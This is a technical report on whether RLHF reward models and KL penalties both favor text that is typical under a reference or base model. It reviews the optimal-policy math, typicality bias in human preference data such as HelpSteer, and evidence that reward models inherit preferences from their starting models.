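# When reward models and KL penalties both favor typical text in RLHF

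## What do the reward model and the KL penalty do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it gives the kind of responses people prefer. Developers use it in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large text collections. A reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, scores each new response. A penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself. The score is usually understood to reflect quality, and the penalty to reflect what ordinary text looks like. But if the reward model also gives higher scores to familiar text, these roles overlap, and both components favor text that was already typical of the earlier model.

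### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Given a prompt x, it supplies a probability for the first token of the response, then for the second token given the first, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

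The letter π stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. Here the actions are tokens.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. This sum depends heavily on length. If every token has probability 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-likelihood of about −69 and a 200-token response has one of about −139. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both the same average, so the choice between total and average can change which of two texts seems more typical. The KL penalty uses the total for the sequence.

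### From preference pairs to a score

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, called the base model. Developers first train it on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train a reward model, and finally optimize the language model against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied these three steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT.

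The data for the reward model are comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score r and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of each winning:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

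If two responses have equal scores, labelers are equally likely to choose either one. If the scores differ by 1, labelers choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary.

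Reward model training does not distinguish good reasons for a labeler's choice from bad ones. Any feature of a text that helps predict the labelers' choices can raise its score, and the reward model may weigh that feature more heavily than people do. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, reports that its larger reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but this reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

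A reward model is also commonly built from a network that has already learned to predict text. In the summarization work, the researchers took the supervised fine-tuned model and added a new output layer that produces a single number. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on different pretrained models differ systematically, even when the preference data and training procedure are identical. This suggests at least one way a pretrained model's probabilities could affect the reward.

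### Training the policy

In the last stage the language model, now the policy π, generates responses, receives scores and changes its parameters to score better. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy generates. It is large when the policy often produces text that the reference policy assigns low probability. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations typically give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the penalty at each token.

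The KL penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and does so poorly on text far from its training data. The summarization researchers trained policies with different penalty strengths and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

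A second reason for the KL penalty would apply even with a perfect reward model. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) points out that a policy that maximizes reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single best response, or on several if they tie. A language model that always gives the same answer has lost most of its usefulness as a text generator.

### What the objective settles on

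The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on RLHF, calls this the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference policy's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale.

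The reason is short. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as r = β(log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Put that into the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

an identity that appears in this form in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The policy has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

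For the question of typical text, it helps to compare two responses a and b, because Z then drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

The reward changes the odds between two responses only through the difference in their scores, and a small β magnifies the effect of that difference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. A slight bias in the reward can therefore change the odds substantially.

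All this describes the best policy among all possible distributions. A real training run uses a network of fixed size and stops after a finite time, so it may only come close to that policy.

### The two halves of the penalty

The KL penalty combines two different pressures. Written with its minus sign, it is

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y | x)]

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The first half is a bonus for variety. The second is a reward for producing text that is likely under the reference policy. Standard RLHF gives the two halves the same weight, β, and Slocum and colleagues base their own method on weighting them separately.

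An early experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows what the KL penalty contributes. The researchers trained a model to continue stories with positive sentiment, and without the penalty it produced gibberish. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, didn't make the text readable. The model still produced strings of repeated adverbs and broken word fragments with a character's name mixed in.

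The KL penalty by itself does not drive a policy toward the reference policy's most probable phrases. Suppose the reference policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward is the same for all three. The table shows the penalty for three candidate policies, calculated with natural logarithms and before multiplication by β.

| Policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under the reference | Sum (−KL) |
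|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Each response a third of the time | 1.10 | −1.34 | −0.24 |
| 60%, 30%, 10%, like the reference | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

Always giving the reference policy's likeliest response maximizes the log-probability term but earns no entropy bonus. Spreading probability evenly across responses maximizes the entropy bonus but lowers the log-probability term. When all rewards are equal, matching the reference policy's probabilities gives the highest total, whatever the value of β. The formula for π* gives the same result, since a constant reward multiplies every probability by the same factor and rescaling removes it. More generally, any two responses with equal rewards keep the odds that the reference policy gave them.

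The KL penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies without exaggerating them. Any exaggeration must come from something else, possibly a reward that also rises with the reference policy's log-probability. Such a reward adds to the penalty's log-probability term but not to its entropy term, so the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to a power γ greater than one, called the sharpening exponent.

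### Three meanings of "typical"

Whether a real reward model does this depends on what sort of familiarity it favors, and the literature deals with at least three.

Words that are common in the language as a whole are often more probable in context than rare words, but not always. For example, although "good" is a more common word than "Ulaanbaatar", any competent language model gives "Ulaanbaatar" a far higher probability as the answer to a question about the capital of Mongolia. In this report, "frequency bias" means a preference for common words, and "typical" describes text to which a stated model assigns high probability in its context.

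That model may be the base model or the reference policy, and the two differ. Given a bare question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as a web page of exam problems would. Supervised fine-tuning makes a direct answer much more likely, often in a recognizable assistant style. A stock opening such as an offer to help can therefore be very probable under the reference policy and fairly improbable under the base model.

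Some of a pretrained model's habits survive instruction tuning. Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured word probabilities in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. When asked for the greatest thing ever, both versions of Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while both versions of Gemma did so for words about relationships. This is evidence that the tuned models inherited one dimension of meaning, but we can infer little from it about how closely the pretrained and tuned distributions agree overall.

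The KL penalty measures divergence only from π_ref, so it favors text that is likely under π_ref. A reward model that favors text likely under the base model duplicates this effect only to the extent that the base model and π_ref agree. One that favors common words duplicates it only to the extent that those words are also probable under π_ref.

### Training without a reward model, or without the penalty

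*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the reference policy's, serve as the reward. It keeps β and π_ref, and under the Bradley-Terry model it has the same optimum as RLHF. If labelers favor familiar text, DPO can also learn that preference from their choices.

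Other recipes keep reinforcement learning and drop the penalty. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty as of 2026. His lecture reports a different trend for agents that use tools and for models that learn from results that can be checked automatically, such as mathematical answers. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his collaborators found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model, which weakens the case for the penalty. Without a KL penalty, a reward bias cannot compound its effect, so the concern about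 double counting applies mainly when training uses both a learned reward model and a reference policy.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues raised that concern in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), after scoring every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as a one-word answer. Most of the models tended to score words higher the more common they are in English. The researchers called this surprising, because a reward model should add information that the distribution of text does not already contain, and they suspected "leakage" from the pretrained models that the reward models were built from. They did not train any policies against these rewards, and they left the question of how far the bias interacts with the KL penalty during training to further work.

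## Do people's preference ratings favor typical text?

Leakage from pretrained models is one way a reward model could come to favor familiar text. Another begins earlier, with a preference for familiar wording among the labelers themselves, which a reward model would pick up from their choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers do have this preference, which they call typicality bias. They consider it a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses when many good ones exist. They write the reward as

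r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the true utility of the response, and α is the weight that labelers give to its typicality, measured by log-likelihood under a base model. In this equation, Zhang and colleagues use π_ref to mean the base model. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A positive α means that labelers tend to prefer the more typical of two equally good responses.

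### Familiarity and ease in psychology

The hypothesis comes from cognitive psychology. In *Attitudinal effects of mere exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters, and photographs of strangers' faces. They saw some items once or twice and others up to 25 times. They gave more favorable ratings to the items they had seen more often, even though they had learned nothing good about them.

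Later research on processing fluency, or how easily people take something in, offers an explanation. In 2009, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed experiments that made material easier or harder to process, for example by changing how clearly it was printed. People tended to like and believe the easier material more. On this account, familiar things are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a merit of the thing itself.

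It is unclear how far this carries over to rating chatbot answers. Zajonc's participants had almost nothing but familiarity to base their ratings on, whereas a labeler has a question, an answer and usually instructions about what counts as good. Labelers also tend to see each response only once, so mere exposure in the strict sense could apply to stock phrases that recur across responses, but not to new sentences that are predictable. Fluency is a more plausible explanation for any preference for typical text, because predictable sentences are generally easier to read.

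Even so, a base model's log-likelihood only roughly indicates how easy a text is for people to read. Legal boilerplate is highly predictable to a model trained on thousands of contracts, but most people find it hard to read. Zhang and colleagues used existing ratings and didn't measure how easily the labelers read the responses.

Some psychology research also suggests that people don't always prefer what is typical. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1989 set of experiments by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout on how people judge new products. Participants rated products that differed moderately from what they expected of the category higher than both typical and very odd ones. If answers to prompts work similarly, people would like somewhat surprising text best.

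### The HelpSteer regressions

To test their hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset from NVIDIA in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the final reward. From the training data they formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed the average log-likelihood per token of each response, ℓ, under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the difference in this average predicts which response has the higher helpfulness rating:

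P(y₁ rated more helpful) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))]

If typicality were unrelated to helpfulness, the estimate α̂ would be close to zero. A second fit used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and added the difference in correctness as another predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | α̂ (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
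|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | +28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | +29 points |

All four estimates are many standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect is moderate. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that when one response is a standard deviation more typical than the other, its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating is about 59% instead of 50%. The paper reports a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points right after the odds ratios for one standard deviation, but that gain covers a span of two standard deviations.

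If the differences in likelihood follow a bell curve, the Llama regression fit implies that the more typical response won about 57% of the time. The Decoder's news story about the research, *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, overstated this effect by reporting that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answers.

The adjusted fits have a smaller α̂ but larger odds ratios than the matched-pair fits because the two measures use different units. α̂ gives the effect of one unit of log-likelihood per token, and the odds ratio gives the effect of one standard deviation. The Llama figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 units among the matched pairs and about 1.3 in the full set. Each unit of typicality matters slightly less in the full set, but the responses differ much more in typicality. Because α̂ is measured per token, it also can't go straight into the formula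 for the sharpening exponent, which uses the log-likelihood of the whole response.

### What matching on correctness leaves open

*Verbalized Sampling* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 with an abstract that still described typicality bias as verified on preference datasets. Its results show only that helpfulness ratings rise with likelihood when correctness ratings are equal. Interpreting this as a bias requires assuming that true utility consists entirely of correctness.

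That assumption is hard to accept. Two explanations of photosynthesis can both be free of errors while one is clear and well organized and the other is muddled. The clear one is more helpful, and it may well be more predictable to a base model too, since muddled text jumps between points in ways that are hard to anticipate. α̂ would then include the labelers' reasonable preference for clarity. Correctness ratings are also coarse, so two responses with the same rating may still differ in accuracy.

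HelpSteer's raters scored each response for coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as correctness and helpfulness. The published fits adjust only for correctness. Adding the other three scores to the regression would show how much of α̂ they account for.

Length is an especially awkward confound because it can affect both sides of the regression. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which features of AI responses are associated with higher human ratings. It compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared. Length had the strongest association, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69 points, followed by lists and headings at 1.93 and coherence at 1.58. Matching on correctness does not directly control for any of these features.

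Length can also raise the average log-likelihood per token. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model doesn't yet know what the text is about, and in a short text they make up more of the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they measured how predictable short stories were. One story consisted of the single word "Silence" and scored as extremely surprising, although the word is ordinary. To deal with this, they put the writing prompt in front of each story before scoring it.

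Zhang and colleagues' formula also conditions on the prompt, which should remove much of this effect. But a long answer still gives the model more context for predicting its later tokens. If people like longer answers, and longer answers have a higher average likelihood per token, then α̂ will be positive even if nobody cares about typicality. Adding length as a predictor in the regression would help rule this out.

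Length can be hard to separate from quality, even in an experiment that manipulates length. In 66.9% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the response that the researchers had constructed to be better. That response was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers had returning annotators judge pairs again with the lengths reversed. They concluded that the results still could not isolate a length bias, because longer responses may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a response to a set word count may also change its quality.

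Typicality is also hard to vary without changing quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and failed for one of their two model families. The methods that made that family's stories less predictable also broke too many of them for a clean comparison.

These confounds would mostly inflate α̂, but leaving a quality out of the regression could also make α̂ too low and hide a bias toward typical text. Omitting insight would have this effect on α̂ if labelers reward insight and the most insightful answers tend to be surprising. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that typical text is associated with higher ratings, but much weaker evidence about why.

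### Is likely text simply better text?

The idea that likely text is good text has a long history in language research. As *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers have often assumed that a model trained on human writing gives higher probability to more human-like text, which people should then judge to be better. Many studies have estimated quality using a model's perplexity, which is lower for text the model gives higher probability. If this is a sound way to estimate quality, part of what Zhang and colleagues call a bias is people correctly recognizing better text.

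People's ratings favor more typical text only up to a point. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowdworkers rate responses with a wide range of log-likelihoods on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, then fell as log-likelihood increased further. The paper calls this decline the "likelihood trap" and does not investigate its cause. Since −58 is a total over all the tokens in a response, it can't serve as a threshold for longer chatbot answers.

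*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes an explanation for where the peak lies. Human-like text, it hypothesizes, carries about as much information as text sampled from a model does on average, so its negative log-likelihood is close to the model's entropy. The most probable text carries less information. In an analysis of human and machine-written text, the information content of high-quality examples was overwhelmingly close to the entropy, as predicted.

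A reward with a single positive α can't fit a curve that rises and then falls. The HelpSteer regression fits the same slope to all pairs, so it could find a positive average even if people start to dislike text beyond a certain level of typicality. RLHF training can move a policy toward more likely text than the labelers compared, and a constant α would keep rewarding typicality there, although the labelers might no longer prefer it.

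### Results from other preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran a second, simpler test on four datasets. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. They used five base models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Most of these datasets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so the researchers couldn't control for correctness as they had with HelpSteer.

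People preferred the more likely response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Zhang and colleagues write that the rates "consistently exceed the 50% chance baseline by 4-12 percentage points", but the lowest rate in their chart is only 1.6 points above chance. The latest version of the preprint, posted on October 10, 2025, still contains the 4-12 point claim. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the lowest rate on its own is compatible with no effect. The lowest rates appear to come from TL;DR, the dataset from OpenAI's early work on summaries.

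In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already computed nearly the same statistic for a different purpose. They measured how often language models give the preferred response the higher likelihood, with and without an adjustment for length. The table gives the range across seven base models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B.

| Dataset | Preferred response likelier, average per token | Preferred response likelier, whole response |
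|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| HH-RLHF, training | 52.7–54.4% | 46.3–46.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |

HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm contain people's judgments of chatbot answers, so they are the closest to the data that RLHF normally uses. Their rates on the per-token measure are at most a few points above 50%. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset, so the margin of error is about three points, and most of the test and validation results are within that margin of 50%.

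In the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from Reddit, a comment counts as preferred if it got more upvotes than another comment despite being posted later. The preferred comment is usually the more typical one in the training data but the less typical one in the test data. This reversal is too large to be sampling error, so whether people prefer the more typical comment evidently depends on which posts are in the sample.

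The association is clearly weaker in some widely used human preference data than in HelpSteer, and it may be absent in some of that data. These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the base models used here are older and mostly smaller than theirs, and they report that larger models tend to show higher rates.

The result depends heavily on the measure, as the last column of the table shows. When Chen and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole response, the preferred response was the less likely one more than half the time in all five samples. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total likelihood, so this result is weak evidence about whether people like predictable wording. But the KL penalty also uses the total, so a preference for long answers can work against the penalty even when a preference for typical wording pushes in the same direction as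 the penalty.

A high rate can also arise for other reasons. In a synthetic dataset of machine-written pairs, Chen and colleagues found that the same seven base models gave the preferred response the higher per-token likelihood in 81.5% to 93.6% of cases. These rates probably reflect the difference in quality between the two sets of responses more than a preference for familiar text.

### Ratings by people and ratings by models

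Some of the labels in Zhang and colleagues' second test came from machines. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, and the Skywork dataset combines human and machine labels. Zhang and colleagues still interpret the rates as a sign of what human annotators prefer, but only the TL;DR and HelpSteer2 results bear directly on human preferences.

Model judges may also favor typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges score low-perplexity text higher than human raters do. If GPT-4 shares this tendency, its ratings in UltraFeedback would exaggerate the human preference for typical text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a more modest link. When a judge model compared answers in Chinese and English, its preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, and it favored English answers even when perplexity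 was equal.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment found an even smaller effect. They had several versions of two 7-billion-parameter models compare pairs of short stories, and controlled for length in the analysis. The OLMo-2 judges slightly favored the more predictable story. Their probability of choosing it rose by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 for each unit of log-likelihood per token. The Zephyr judges leaned slightly the other way. For all but one of the seven judges, the result was compatible with zero. By comparison, the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 corresponds to a rise of about 0.14 when the two responses start out evenly matched. The judges and texts are too different for a strict comparison, but evidently not every rater strongly prefers predictable writing.

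### Creative writing and expert readers

Typicality should matter most in creative writing, where many responses can be equally good and correctness hardly applies. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers trained in graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

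When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the groups disagreed sharply about writing quality. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt over the human one were 0.13 to 1 for trained readers and 1.82 to 1 for general readers. Trained readers penalized text that an AI detector easily identified, while general readers did not. Features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the trained readers' penalty.

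The researchers did not measure likelihood, and AI and human excerpts differ in many ways besides how typical they are. Still, their results suggest that a single α may not fit all raters. Preference labels from the general public could reward stock phrasing that experts would mark down. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more about writing quality, reaching 0.41 against 0.08 for the general readers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

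But a taste for cliché alone doesn't explain the general readers' choices. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's complete works largely removed the stock AI style, and the detector flagged only 3% of the excerpts instead of 97%. If general readers had liked the earlier excerpts for their familiar phrasing, they should have liked the new ones less. Instead, their odds of choosing the AI excerpt over the human one rose to 5.42 to 1.

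## Do trained reward models favor typical text?

A reward model could favor typical text even if its human labelers did not, because it may keep some preferences of the language model it was built from. Researchers have looked for these preferences using several measures of familiarity, including how common a word is in English, how likely a response is under one language model, and how much more likely it is under one model than under others. These measures can disagree, so their results have different implications for the KL penalty.

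### Common words as one-word answers

The evidence on common words comes from the 2025 study in which Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how well reward models pick the better response. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the researchers also tried "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The vocabularies hold about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. For tokens that are English words, the researchers tested whether the score rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive slope.

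| Prompt | Frequency alone | Adjusted for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

Positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones, and they also make better answers to a question about the best thing ever. A reward model that scored words by meaning alone would therefore appear to reward frequency. The adjustment controls for this by holding each word's emotional value constant, which removes most of the effect for "best" and some of it for "greatest". For "worst", the fitting answers are negative and so less common, which means that scoring by meaning alone would appear to penalize frequency. There, the adjustment makes the effect slightly more widespread.

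Eight of ten models favor common words as names for the worst thing ever. Sentiment can't explain this, but how well the words answer the question might. Basic concepts usually have common names, and a sensible person would probably answer "war" or "death" before "ransomware". The regressions don't include a measure of how well each word fits the question.

The counts have other limits. They cover models whose slope is statistically significant, and with many words in the sample even a slight slope can be significant. The ten models are also related, since all of them start from Llama 3 or Gemma 2 models and three developers made eight of them. Sentiment ratings exist only for some words, so the adjusted regressions probably used smaller samples, which alone could make some slopes insignificant. Tokenizers split most rare words into several tokens, so a test of single tokens mainly compares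 common words with moderately uncommon ones.

### High scores for unlikely answers

A few rare words score very well. A reward model built on Gemma 2 2B ranks "sonder" just below "love" and "felicity" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. The regressions presumably leave the word out, because their frequency data come from the British National Corpus, a collection of 20th-century texts that predate it. When the possible answers were Wikipedia concepts, another reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. These exceptions are compatible with a frequency bias across many words, but other features can evidently outweigh frequency.

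Word frequency also differs from likelihood in context, and the difference is large for this prompt. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the Gemma models themselves give to the first token of an answer. Several base models put "The", "I" or "Well" near the top, because an answer could easily begin that way. Base models also ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" highly, but none of these is among the top answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models.

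The most likely answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B include "Love", "Hope", "Joy" and "Wonder", and the reward model built on Gemma 2 2B also scores these words highly. On this prompt, the reward model's top-scoring words look more like the instruction-tuned model's answers than the base model's. This matters for the KL penalty because the reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model. But the comparison is an impression from two lists of words rather than a measured correlation, and "Love" may score highly simply because it is a good answer.

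Longer answers give clearer evidence that text doesn't have to be likely to score well. The researchers searched for high-scoring strings with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", the Gemma 2 2B reward model gave 9.7 to a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The top one-word answers to the "greatest" prompt scored only about 4.5. Any competent language model would give the longer string a tiny probability, so this reward model can't be penalizing unlikely text very heavily. However, the algorithm searches for such exceptions, so they reveal little about how the reward varies among ordinary responses.

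### What reward models inherit

Leakage would explain the systematic differences that Christian and colleagues found in 2026 between reward models built on different language models. With 27 positively framed versions of the prompt, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The ten top-scoring tokens included an average of five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for the Llama-based models. With 27 negatively framed versions, such as those about the worst thing ever, the difference in rankings reversed.

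To see whether training removes this difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same data and settings for both and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

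More data reduced the difference, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it. Even after training on that many pairs, reward models built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, still differed from both of the others. Two reward models from another developer still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

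Only the starting model varied in the controlled runs, so it must have caused the difference. The rewards also differ in the same direction as the language models' word probabilities, which makes leakage a plausible explanation. But comparing two families reveals only the preferences they don't share. If Llama and Gemma led reward models to favor stock phrases equally, this comparison would show no difference. The study is good evidence that reward models inherit something from their starting models, but it can't establish that they inherit a general preference for likely text.

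### Likely under one model but not others

For full-length responses, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared rewards directly with likelihoods. They took 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had five reward models score all 4,800 responses. They then computed the log-likelihood of each response under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Because these models divide text into tokens differently, they divided by the response's length in bytes:

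s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Next, they subtracted the median of this value across the other nine models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward to test whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that is unusually likely under model m.

The subtraction removes typicality that is shared across the models. Suppose a response full of stock phrases has s = −0.3 under all ten models, and a more original one has s = −0.8 under all ten. The first is much more typical, but Δs is zero for both. A reward that depended only on this shared typicality would therefore show no correlation with Δs. Fein and colleagues made the adjustment to separate the style of a particular model from how common a text is in general.

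| Reward model | Average absolute correlation | With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With its own starting model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not among the ten | −0.23 |

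An average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to only 1% of the variation in reward ranks, though the figure can exceed 10% for individual language models. These reward models give higher scores to some model styles and, as the negative correlations show, lower scores to others.

If inheritance were the main cause, each reward model should correlate most strongly with its own starting model. Instead, all five correlate most strongly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the two Llama-based reward models, their own starting model ranks second. For the larger Qwen-based one, it ranks fourth, and the smaller one's correlation with its starting model is slightly negative.

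Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may have picked up the styles of the models that wrote their preference data. This can't fully explain the shared peak, since OpenAssistant released its reward model in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be relatively good at predicting the kinds of answers reward models rate highly, such as clear and well-organized ones. In that case, part of the correlation would reflect quality.

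The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whereas RLHF depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ a lot. In the same paper's experiments on length, an existing correction nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length but left a clear one within prompts.

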